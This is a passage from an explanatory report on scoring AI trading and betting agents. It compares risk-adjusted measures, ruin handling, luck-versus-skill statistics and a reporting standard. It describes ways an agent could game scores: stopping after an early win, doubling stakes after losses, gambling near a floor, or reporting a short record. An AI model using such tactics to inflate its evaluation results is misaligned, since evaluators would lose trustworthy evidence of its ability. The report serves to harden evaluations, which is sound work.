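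Goetzmann and colleagues connect this to a case reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, claimed in 1998 to have "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". It appears to have sold put options on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes two ways to manipulate a performance measure without using options. A manager who holds rarely traded assets can report a loss gradually over several months, which lowers the standard deviation of returns without changing their average. A manager who gets lucky early can move everything into cash for the rest of the period. An AI agent in a simulator usually can't misreport its balance, but it can easily stop trading after an early gain.

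### Drawdown, shortfall and quantiles

Scores based on losses avoid the objection that the Sharpe ratio treats gains as risk. The best known is maximum drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak:

maximum drawdown = the largest value of (highest balance so far − current balance) / (highest balance so far).

The steady agent's typical maximum drawdown over 200 bets is about 70%, if we approximate the logarithm of its wealth by a continuous random walk. The doubling agent's is about 12%, because a typical run includes a streak of seven losses, which costs 127 units out of roughly 1,070. Ranking by drawdown therefore puts the doubling agent, which has no edge, far ahead of the steady agent, which has a good one.

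A successful run can include a large drawdown. In KellyBench (Grady et al.), the bankroll in GPT-5.4's best run reached £496, then fell to about £108, a drawdown of 78%, before the lucky win on Arsenal against Aston Villa. No other run finished with a higher return.

Maximum drawdown also depends on the length of the record and how often the evaluator checks the balance. It can only stay the same or grow as a record gets longer, so an agent that has traded for three years is at a disadvantage against one that started last month. If the evaluator checks the balance only once a fortnight, a fall that reverses within a few days may not appear.

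The Calmar ratio is the annual return divided by the maximum drawdown, so it rewards profit as well as caution. Using typical values for a whole run, the steady agent's return over drawdown is 172%/70%, or about 2.5, and the doubling agent's is 10%/12%, or about 0.8. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, this score distinguishes the steady agent from the leveraged one, whose typical result is −1. However, an agent that wins its first bet and then stops has no drawdown, so its ratio is infinite. An agent making a fair even-money bet would achieve this half the time.

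Expected shortfall is the average of the worst outcomes, usually the worst 5%. In the worst 5% of runs, the steady agent loses 83% of its money on average and the doubling agent loses 97%. The ranking reverses for the worst 20%, where the steady agent loses 55% on average and the doubling agent loses 39%. About 9% of the doubling agent's runs end in ruin, so its worst 5% are all ruined runs, while its worst 20% also include many that made a profit. An evaluator with only five runs can't measure the worst 5%.

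A quantile is the outcome that a given share of runs fall below. The median, or 50% quantile, ranks the steady agent first. The 10% quantile, which an evaluator worried about bad outcomes might prefer, ranks the doubling agent first. Fewer than one in ten of the doubling agent's runs end in ruin, so it still shows its usual 10% profit at that quantile, while the steady agent shows a 55% loss. The size of any loss beyond the chosen quantile doesn't affect the score, so an agent can keep large losses out of its score by making them slightly rarer. Expected shortfall includes those losses in an average.

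The median is a good defence against lottery strategies, but it ignores skill at rare events. An agent that correctly buys cheap crash protection every year will show a small loss in its median run, even if one crash in ten years repays the cost many times over.

### Log wealth and the problem of ruin

The average log of final wealth avoids several of these weaknesses. It counts every outcome and distinguishes good stakes from bad ones. The steady agent averages +1.00, from 200 bets that add an average of 0.0050 each, while the leveraged agent averages −17.8. An agent with the right probabilities can't raise its expected score by moving away from the Kelly stake.

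KellyBench uses this score to reward its agents. After each matchday, the agent receives

reward = ln(bankroll after the matchday / bankroll before it).

When the rewards are summed over the season, the intermediate bankrolls cancel, leaving ln(final bankroll/starting bankroll), so the total doesn't depend on the path to the final balance. Doubling the bankroll adds 0.69 whether the agent has £220 or £2.20. Losing half subtracts 0.69, and losing 90% subtracts 2.30. Losing everything gives a reward of minus infinity, which no earlier or later success can offset.

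Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy, and Grady and colleagues don't specify what reward an agent receives when that happens. A bankrupt agent can't continue, because the benchmark's tools require it to place a bet before moving to the next matchday, and every stake must be positive and no larger than the bankroll. In one bankrupt Gemini run, the agent went into a long loop of checking the fixtures and its empty account.

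The headline table reports average return instead of log wealth, which is minus infinity for a ruined run, and has a separate column for ruin. That column records only whether any of a model's five runs lost everything, so GLM-5, with one ruined run, gets the same "Yes" as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three. Average log wealth would also fail to distinguish the two, because a single ruined run makes the average minus infinity.

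The simplest remedy is to set a floor, raising any balance below some minimum to that minimum before taking the logarithm. The table below applies three floors to the run results that Grady and colleagues report. For GPT-5.4, they give only the average, best and worst returns, so the other runs are known only to within a narrow range. One result each for Claude and GLM-5 is the model's total minus its other four results.

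| Model | Ruined runs | Average log score, floor of 10% of the starting bankroll | Floor of 1% | Floor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | −0.11 to −0.14 | −0.11 to −0.14 | −0.11 to −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | −0.90 | −1.36 | −1.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | −1.53 | −2.91 | −4.29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | −2.00 | −2.92 | −3.84 |

The first three places don't change, but whether Gemini or Kimi comes last depends on the floor. Gemini had more ruined runs, but Kimi's surviving runs were much worse. With a floor of 1%, the two are nearly tied.

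A floor also gives a nearly bankrupt agent a reason to gamble. Suppose the floor is $10 and the agent has $10 left. If it stakes everything on a fair even-money bet, a win raises its score by 0.69 and a loss leaves it unchanged, so the bet raises its expected score by 0.35.

The evaluator can prevent this by adding a small reserve to every final balance instead. If the reserve is $10, the score is ln(balance + $10). A ruined agent then gets a very bad but finite score, and a fair bet always lowers the expected score. The reserve slightly raises the best stake. For the steady agent's bet, it becomes 10% of the combined balance and reserve, which is $101 with a balance of $1,000 and $2 with a balance of $10. Staking the whole bankroll becomes optimal only when the balance falls to about $1.11. The size of the reserve is still arbitrary, and it affects comparisons like the one between Gemini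 and Kimi much as a floor does.

Evaluators could also publish the ruin rate separately and average the logs of the surviving runs. This needs no arbitrary number, but readers have to look at both figures. On surviving runs alone, Gemini averages −0.36 and GLM-5 averages −0.55, so Gemini would rank higher even though it went bankrupt three times as often. The best option is probably to publish the number of ruined runs beside a log score that uses a reserve announced in advance.

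### Choosing a level of risk aversion

Log wealth is one of a family of scores that economists use to describe how much people dislike risk. In the family with constant relative risk aversion, the value a person attaches to final wealth W is

W^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ),

or ln W when ρ = 1. A higher ρ means a stronger dislike of risk. "Constant relative" means that a person who would risk 10% of $1,000 on some bet would also risk 10% of $1 million on it.

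To turn this value back into dollars, the evaluator calculates a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed balance that such a person would consider exactly as good as the agent's uncertain one:

certainty equivalent = (average of W^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ)).

With ρ = 0, this is simply the mean balance, and as ρ approaches 1 it becomes the balance whose logarithm equals the average log. The steady agent's certainty equivalent is a profit of 632% at ρ = 0 and 172% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 2, its bets are worth exactly nothing, because the average of one over the growth factor is

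0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9 = 1.

At ρ = 3, the steady agent's certainty equivalent is a loss of 63%, so an evaluator with that much risk aversion would rather hold cash than give the agent money. The agent's edge is the same in each case, but the ideal stake for this bet falls from 10% of the bankroll at ρ = 1 to 5% at ρ = 2 and about 3.3% at ρ = 3. The evaluator's choice of ρ therefore determines how much betting is too much.

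In the betting rules Li describes, Prophet Arena uses the same family only to set the imaginary bettor's stakes. The score is still an average return, so risk aversion affects the bets but not how their results are scored.

### A score that resists manipulation

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, found that managers could game popular scores substantially even when trading costs were high. They also worked out which scores managers can't game. Rácz lists four conditions that such a score must meet:

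1. It gives each record a single number, so that the evaluator can rank them.
2. It depends on percentage returns and not on the amount of money managed.
3. Someone without information can't expect to raise it by departing from the benchmark, which is the portfolio an uninformed investor should hold. Someone with information can.
4. It is consistent with the standard theory of how markets set prices.

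These conditions restrict the formula a great deal. The score must rise with every return, or it could miss a riskless profit. It must be concave, meaning that each extra dollar of gain counts for less than the one before, or agents could raise it by adding leverage. It must also treat each period separately, so that agents gain nothing by changing their risk in response to their earlier results. Together with the fourth condition, this leaves an average of powers:

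score = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln(average over all periods of ((1 + r)/(1 + r_f))^(1−ρ)),

where r is the agent's return in a period, r_f is the risk-free return and Δt is the length of the period in years. The result is the extra annual return, above the risk-free rate, that would be as good as the agent's record if it were certain.

The formula divides by zero at ρ = 1, but when ρ is very close to 1, x^(1−ρ) is approximately 1 + (1 − ρ) ln x. Substituting this and cancelling (1 − ρ) leaves the average of ln((1 + r)/(1 + r_f)), divided by Δt. This is the log growth above the risk-free rate, so KellyBench's reward belongs to the same family, with a risk-free rate of zero.

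In an investment contest, the evaluator can choose ρ so that the benchmark itself is the best portfolio for someone without information. Rácz gives the formula

ρ = (ln(average of 1 + r_b) − ln(1 + r_f)) / variance of ln(1 + r_b),

where r_b is the benchmark's return. If a share index returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of about 16%, and cash returns 3%, ρ is roughly 1.9. Ingersoll and Welch's paper uses values from 2 to 4, which by Rácz's account suit portfolios with leverage between 1.75 and 0.75. Sports betting has no such benchmark, since an uninformed bettor should stay out of the market. The evaluator has to choose ρ by judgement, and ρ = 1 is a natural choice for measuring long-run growth.

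"Manipulation-proof" describes the expected score. A short record can still overstate an agent's performance, because the score doesn't reflect losses that haven't happened yet. The doubling agent survives 91% of runs, and in those runs every round is profitable, so its score is positive at every ρ. With ρ = 3, the steady agent's typical score is negative, so a ranking based on one run would usually put the doubling agent ahead.

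Rácz describes a warning sign for records like this, called the doubt ratio. It is roughly

1 + 2 × (average excess return)/(variance of returns),

which is the level of risk aversion at which the record would be worth no more than cash. The steady agent's ratio is about 2. A very high value suggests either extreme caution or risks that haven't shown up in the returns. In a 2010 study of 1,710 hedge funds that Rácz summarises, 34 had a ratio significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also raised suspicions about 80% of those.

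The doubling agent's daily record before ruin has a doubt ratio of about 4,500, so this test would easily flag it. Lo's crash-insurance fund would pass, with a doubt ratio of only about 20 implied by its average return and Sharpe ratio. Its ratio is low because a few bad months in its eight-year record kept the variance high. Both strategies sell protection against rare events, but the test would flag only the one with unnaturally smooth returns.

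### The four agents under every score

The table shows results for runs of about 200 bets. These are the true values that an evaluator would find after a very large number of runs. Losses above 99.5% appear as −100%.

| Score | Calculation for the steady agent | Steady | Leveraged | Doubling | Lottery | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean profit | 1.01²⁰⁰ − 1 | +632% | about +1.7 million % | 0% | 0% | **Leveraged** |
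| Sharpe ratio per bet | 0.01/0.0995 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | **Tie** |
| Sortino ratio per bet | 0.01/0.067 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | **Tie** |
| Typical maximum drawdown | random-walk approximation | 70% | 100% | 12% | 100% | **Doubling** |
| Typical return over drawdown | 1.72/0.70 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | Steady |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | average profit after 98 wins or fewer | −83% | −100% | −97% | −100% | Steady |
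| Median profit | 1.1¹¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰ − 1 | +172% | −100% | +10% | −100% | Steady |
| 10% quantile of profit | 1.1¹⁰¹ × 0.9⁹⁹ − 1 | −55% | −100% | +10% | −100% | **Doubling** |
| Average change in log wealth | 200 × 0.0050 | +1.00 | −17.8 | −∞ | −∞ | Steady |
| Certainty equivalent, ρ = 2 | (0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9)⁻²⁰⁰ − 1 | 0% | −100% | −100% | −100% | Steady |

The bold entries mark the scores on which the steady agent ties for first or is beaten. The doubling agent's log score is minus infinity because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing its first round, before it has set any winnings aside.

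A fifth agent that held cash throughout would come first on drawdown and expected shortfall, tie with the steady agent at ρ = 2, and beat it on the 10% quantile. Scores that measure only losses can't distinguish an agent that manages risk well from one that does nothing, so they are better used as limits than as rankings. An evaluator might, for example, rank agents by log wealth and separately report which ones lost more than half their money in any run.

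### Ranking on a risk-adjusted score

Ranking agents by Sharpe ratio or log wealth is still a contest for rank, so the earlier results about such contests apply. If ten agents without an edge each trade for a year, the best of them will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on average, by chance alone. An agent competing for first place benefits from anything that makes its estimated ratio more variable, and the easiest way to do that is to have a shorter record.

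Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, had five models manage a simulated $1 million portfolio of large American companies for a year, with a decision every two weeks. Each model worked both as a single agent and as a committee of agents with fixed roles. The committee version of Qwen3-235B had the highest Sharpe ratio, 9.82, and beat all eight of the simple investment strategies used for comparison, but it had completed only 5 of the 26 rounds.

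In the other rounds, Qwen3 kept calling the same analysis tools until it filled its context window, the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once. It never got past ten rounds in seven attempts. Working as a single agent, the same model completed all its runs and averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.20. Among the versions that finished reliably, the committee version of Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best ratio, 3.21.

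A short record helps even when nobody chooses which rounds to drop. An annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 over 26 fortnightly rounds and about 2.3 over five. If ten agents have no skill and one of them reports only five rounds, that agent comes first roughly a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. An organiser can remove this advantage by counting every missed round as a return of zero, or by refusing to rank agents that haven't finished.

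Very high ratios from short contests need the same caution. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran trading agents on live prices for two months. Holding Tesla shares gave a Sharpe ratio of 6.00, well above the 4.26 of the analyst with perfect foresight, because the shares happened to rise 47%. One agent using GPT-4.1 reached 6.47, with a smaller gain of 41% but also a smaller drawdown. Over two months, the difference between 6.00 and 6.47 is far too small to be evidence of skill.

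The choice of score can also change the ranking of agents whose results are indistinguishable. Qu and Chen removed parts of one agent, such as its memory or its news feed, to see which mattered. Repeated runs of the complete agent varied by about 0.42 in Sharpe ratio, and no removal had an effect clearly distinguishable from this variation. They give full results for eight versions of the agent, two of which faced higher trading costs. Among these, the complete agent ranks sixth by Sharpe ratio, fifth by Sortino ratio and third by return over drawdown. A developer who chose the score after seeing the results could make the complete agent look mediocre or quite good.

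The same agent had nearly the same Sharpe ratio as the American share index (2.26 compared with 2.29), but its ratio of return to drawdown was more than twice the index's. Qu and Chen think the benchmark's own constraints, such as caps on position sizes, probably produced the smaller drawdown, because it persisted when they removed the agent's optional parts. They didn't test the constraints separately. If they are right, the better score reflects the evaluation's rules more than the model.

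An agent can also get a respectable Sharpe ratio by trading very little. Suppose it makes one winning bet in a year and otherwise holds cash, and the evaluator records returns over n equal periods. If the bet returns x, the average return is x/n and the sample standard deviation is x/√n, so the ratio per period is 1/√n. Multiplying by √n to annualize it gives exactly 1. The size of the bet cancels out, so a lucky gain of one penny gives the same ratio as a large gain.

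An agent could have topped the KellyBench table without luck by staking a penny on each of the 120 matchdays. It would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, or about 0.5%, which is better than every model's average return and average log score. A good score should reward such caution in an agent without an edge, but the evaluator would learn only that the agent had bet almost nothing. The table therefore needs to show how much each agent staked as well as how much it kept.

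## Telling skill from luck and market exposure

An agent that is up 20% after a year of trading may have chosen well, been lucky, or just held shares while the market rose. More data gradually reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of market exposure, which the evaluator has to measure separately.

### How long a track record has to be

A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, the typical size of its random error. The usual threshold is 2, because chance alone moves an estimate that far from zero only about 5% of the time. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out the standard error of a Sharpe ratio. With independent daily returns over T years, the standard error of the annual ratio is about 1/√T, so an agent with an annual ratio of S has

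t ≈ S × √T.

An agent with a true ratio of 1 has a 50% chance of a t-statistic of at least 2 after four years, and an 80% chance after about eight years. If the true ratio is 0.5, those periods are 16 and 32 years. The documentation for a statistics package hosted by the R Project includes a simulated example with eight years of daily returns and a true ratio of about 0.48. The estimated ratio is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.35, which gives a t-statistic of only 1.6.

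The same formula works for bets. The steady agent has a Sharpe ratio of 0.1005 per bet, so it needs about 400 bets to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. The 200 bets in the earlier comparison give it only 1.4.

### The best of many entries

These figures apply to one agent chosen in advance. The winner of a leaderboard has to pass a harder test, because the best of many unskilled entries will look good by chance. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, replace zero with a hurdle, the ratio that the best of N unskilled entries would be expected to reach:

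hurdle = standard error × (0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(N × e))),

where z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

Φ((S − hurdle) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²)),

where S is the observed ratio per period and n is the number of periods. The last square root allows for lopsided returns and extreme values. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that measures confidence that the true ratio is above the hurdle.

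Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena had 32 accounts. Suppose a contest of that size lasts a year, and the winner has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 from normally distributed daily returns. Judged alone, that ratio would give 98% confidence that the winner has skill. But the best of 32 unskilled accounts would have an expected ratio of about 2.1, so the deflated confidence is only 46%. The winner would need a ratio of about 3.8 to reach 95%. If the contest lasted four years, the expected best ratio among unskilled accounts would fall to about 1.05, and a ratio of 2 would give 97% deflated confidence.

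With a short record, the hurdle can be too high for almost any strategy to clear. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts 545 trials and has 139 test days, which gives a hurdle Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, no better than chance would produce.

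Counting the trials is the hard part. Many of the 901 rules were probably near copies of each other, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the number of independent trials. On an AI leaderboard, the number of public entries may understate the number of trials. A developer who tried 20 prompts in private and entered the best one has used 20 trials, but the organiser sees only one.

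### More runs or more periods

Repeated runs on the same market history average out only the randomness in the agent's own decisions, not the luck of having a strategy that suits that history. Let A be the standard deviation caused by the agent's randomness and H the standard deviation caused by the choice of period. With P periods and R runs in each,

standard error of the average = √(H²/P + A²/(P × R)).

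The average gap of 5.2 percentage points between runs with different seeds in Wang's stock-trading benchmark, rta-bench-1, gives an idea of A. It implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points if the results follow a bell curve. Repeating a run with the same seed gave an average gap of 5.4 points, so fixing the seed didn't make the agents predictable. If H is 6 points, an assumption for illustration, the standard errors are:

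| Periods | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 2.9 points |

Five runs in five different periods are worth far more than 100 runs in one.

Wang tested six models in three periods of the American stock market. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten of 56 large companies, and made decisions after every fifth trading day. It couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices. The table shows average returns from the runs in which Wang disguised the company names and dates:

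| | Rising market, 2026 | Falling market, 2022 | Crash and rebound, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
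| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

GPT-5.6 Luna came second in the rising market and last in 2020. Claude Haiku 5.5 came first in 2022 with almost no exposure to the market. An evaluator who tested only one of these periods would have published a different ranking, no matter how many runs they included. The three Claude models also had only one disguised run per period, so their rankings are especially uncertain.

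Some impressive results have not held up in longer tests. The developers of FinMem, a trading agent built on a language model, reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla over six months in which the shares fell 20.5%. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two OpenAI models and got gains of 5.3% and 19.9%. They then used their framework, FINSABER, to test such agents on data from 2004 to 2024, including data on companies that were later delisted.

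In one of these tests, FINSABER picked five random stocks for each time window, 91 in total. Buying and holding them returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for the agent FinAgent and −0.1% for the agent FinMem. On stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent returned more than buying and holding, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

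The drawback of older periods is that a model may have memorized them from its training data. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without showing it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Memory should help an agent in a backtest, so it is unlikely to explain FINSABER's poor results, but a good result from those years would need more checking. A simulator avoids this problem by generating new worlds.

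### Taking out the market

To separate choice from exposure, Wang fits an equation to each run's daily returns:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error.

The first factor is the S&P 500's return above cash. The other three are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and stocks that have recently done well. The coefficients measure the agent's exposure to each factor, and alpha is the average return that the factors don't explain.

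None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. In the median run, market exposure accounted for 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their size. All six models lost less than the S&P 500 in 2022, but mainly because they held an average of only 44% of their money in stocks.

A single run could reveal skill only if the effect was very large. The typical standard error of alpha was 7.2% a year, so a run needed an alpha of about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval treats each combination of model and period as independent, although there were only three periods, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, the average gives no sign of stock-picking skill that single runs were too noisy to detect.

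*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes KTD-Fin, a benchmark that makes a similar correction for the stocks of large Chinese companies. Ten models traded for 548 days, from January 2024 to April 2026, seeing only prices and trading volumes, with names and dates hidden. For each day, Zhu and colleagues estimate the return common to all stocks and the returns of nine styles, such as recent winners or volatile stocks. They attribute whatever an agent's holdings earned beyond these returns to its stock selection.

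| Model | Return, median run | Total, average of runs | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +70.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +36.9 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +53.3 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +51.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +48.6 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +33.3 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
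| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +23.4 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +18.6 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +5.1 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | −23.7 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The last four columns are in percentage points. Five models beat the index, which rose 36.9%, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection score above zero, and only slightly. It ranks fourth by return and first by selection, while GPT-5.5 drops from second to sixth.

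Zhu and colleagues consider the two rankings very different, but much of the difference comes from comparing median returns with averages. GPT-5.5 ranks second by median return but fifth by average total, which is far lower than its median would suggest. When both rankings use averages, no model moves more than two places. The correction changes the conclusion about skill much more than it changes the order.

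The very low selection scores may also include trading costs. The returns appear to be net of costs, and the three parts add up to the total return, so the costs must be in one of them, probably selection. The four models with the worst selection also traded the most. Replacing a whole portfolio costs about 0.2%, so an agent that did so 100 times a year would lose about 20% to trading costs alone.

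### When the correction removes skill

A method that multiplies each month's holdings by that month's market return attributes profit from good timing to the market. Suppose the market rises 10% in one month and falls 10% in the next. An agent that holds the market in the first month and cash in the second earns 10%, and the method attributes all of it to the market. KTD-Fin seems to do the same calculation daily, so the market part of its results, which ranges from 29.5 to 42.5 points, would include any profit from being invested at the right time.

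An equation with one fixed market coefficient gives this agent more credit, because the coefficient is 0.5 and leaves an alpha of 5% a month. But an equation with a momentum factor can remove credit from an agent that works out for itself that recent winners tend to keep rising. Whether the agent deserves that credit depends on the evaluator's purpose. An investor can buy the same exposure cheaply elsewhere, but a researcher testing whether a model can discover a strategy would want to count it.

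A fairer split separates average exposure from timing. In the two-month example, the agent held half its money in the market on average, and the market's monthly returns added up to zero, so average exposure earned nothing. Timing earned 10 points and selection earned nothing. Wang applied this split to a pilot study in which four risk rules in the instructions, such as holding more cash in uncertain markets, improved returns. Of the 9.0-point gain in summed daily returns, 4.6 points came from holding less stock on average, 3.7 from timing and 1.0 from stock selection.

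The timing gain did not recur in a follow-up with one model and two seeds per period, where the same four rules lowered the return by 7.5 points (interval −23.1 to +6.2). Without prompting, the agents timed the 2020 crash poorly. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

### Comparing each decision with chance

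A run produces one final balance but many decisions. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by how the stock performed afterwards compared with the S&P 500. Wang then replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the choice to buy or sell. Wang repeated this 1,000 times and calculated the percentage of random versions each run beat.

The random choices are a better baseline for judging skill than the S&P 500, because Wang's list contains companies that are large today, so in past years almost any choice from it would have done well. Over the 20 trading days after a purchase, the stocks that the agents bought beat the index by 1.01% on average, but the stocks that they sold also beat it, by 0.94%.

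Without skill, a run should beat 50% of its random versions on average. The agents' runs beat 54%. Even if all 91 runs were independent, that average would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be luck. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile, and nearly as many, six, were below the 5th.

This comparison tests only stock picking, because the random versions use the same sectors, days and stake sizes. An evaluator who cares about stake sizes still needs a score such as log wealth.

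### Getting more from each run

Giving all agents identical conditions removes the luck they share. Suppose two agents have true Sharpe ratios of 1 and 0.5. If their returns are independent, the difference takes about 32 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. If they trade the same market and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, it takes about three years. In duplicate poker matches, two players similarly play each deal twice, swapping cards in between. The added precision applies only to the conditions tested, so the evaluator still needs several periods.

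AIVAT, a method from poker research, removes luck from the score. After each random event, such as the deal of a card, it estimates how much the event changed the player's expected winnings and subtracts that amount. It can do the same for the actions of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Because the evaluator knows the probability of each event, the corrections average to zero, so even a poor estimate of the winnings doesn't bias the final score.

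The same idea works for a simulated bet. Suppose an agent stakes $100 at even money with a true 55% chance of winning, for an expected profit of $10. The evaluator wrongly estimates that a win is worth $60 and a loss costs $60, which gives an average of $6. A win is then $54 luckier than average and a loss $66 unluckier:

- adjusted score after a win: $100 − $54 = $46
- adjusted score after a loss: −$100 + $66 = −$34

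The average is still 0.55 × $46 − 0.45 × $34 = $10, but the standard deviation falls from about $99 to $40, so the evaluator needs only about a sixth as many bets for the same precision.

The method fails if the evaluator uses the wrong probabilities. If the evaluator assumed a 50% chance in this example and valued wins and losses correctly, every adjusted score would be zero and the agent's edge would disappear. Nobody knows the true probability that Burnley will beat Manchester City, and using the bookmaker's odds would remove the skill that a betting test is meant to measure. The method suits card games and simulators, where the program draws the random events.

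Forecasts can provide more evidence than bets, since an agent can give a probability for every event, including those it wouldn't bet on. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, score agents by how far their Brier score beats that of the market price. They calculate how many forecasts an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage, using a 5% significance level and forecasts that typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points:

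number of forecasts ≈ 0.139 / advantage².

Detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400. The published leaderboard shows simulated results for invented agents. Three of the agents had information that the market lacked, but their t-statistics after 350 forecasts were only between 1.0 and 1.4.

The formula also assumes that events are independent, which was clearly untrue of Prediction Arena's weather markets. Another test can sometimes detect skill with fewer forecasts than the Brier score needs. An agent whose probabilities are exactly right and differ from the market price by 15 percentage points has a Brier score advantage of 0.0225, which takes about 275 forecasts to detect. Buying one contract on the agent's side of each price would reveal its skill in about 70 forecasts, because this tests only whether the agent is on the right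 side of the price.

### A reporting standard for a small evaluation

Suppose an evaluator compares six stock-trading models and can afford 20 runs of each. Using the earlier standard deviations, five periods with four runs in each give a standard error of about 2.9 points. All models should trade the same periods, and the evaluator should fix the periods, instructions and main score before seeing any results. The entry for one model might look like this:

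| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | 5 one-year periods, 4 runs in each, no runs excluded |
| Versions tried | 3 sets of instructions per model, 18 trials in all |
| Average profit | +4%, 95% interval −4% to +12% |
| Full distribution | Final balance of all 20 runs, grouped by period |
| Ruin | 0 of 20 runs, true rate possibly as high as 14% |
| Exposure | 60% of money in stocks on average, highest leverage 1.0 |
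| Sources of profit | Average exposure +5 points, timing −2, selection +1 |
| Decisions | Better than 53% of random choices on the same days |
| Place | Not distinguishable from second to fifth |

The evaluator should calculate the interval from the five period averages, because 20 runs in five periods are not 20 independent results. With so few periods, the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2. The evaluator should calculate a similar interval for the difference between each pair of models, and publish which of the two ranks higher only if that interval excludes zero.

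The ruin rate needs its own confidence interval because 20 runs without ruin are weak evidence that the rate is low. An agent with a true ruin rate of 14% would still survive all 20 independent runs about 5% of the time. The doubling agent, which goes broke in about 9% of its runs, would survive all 20 about 14% of the time. The evaluator should therefore also publish every trade, so that others can check whether stakes rise after losses.

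At KellyBench's cost of roughly $2,000 per run, 20 runs would cost $40,000 per model. An evaluator with a quarter of that budget should keep all five periods and do one run in each, since this raises the standard error only from 2.9 to 3.4 points. But five runs without a bankruptcy are compatible with a ruin rate as high as 45%, so a test that small gives some information about average profit but almost none about the risk of ruin.
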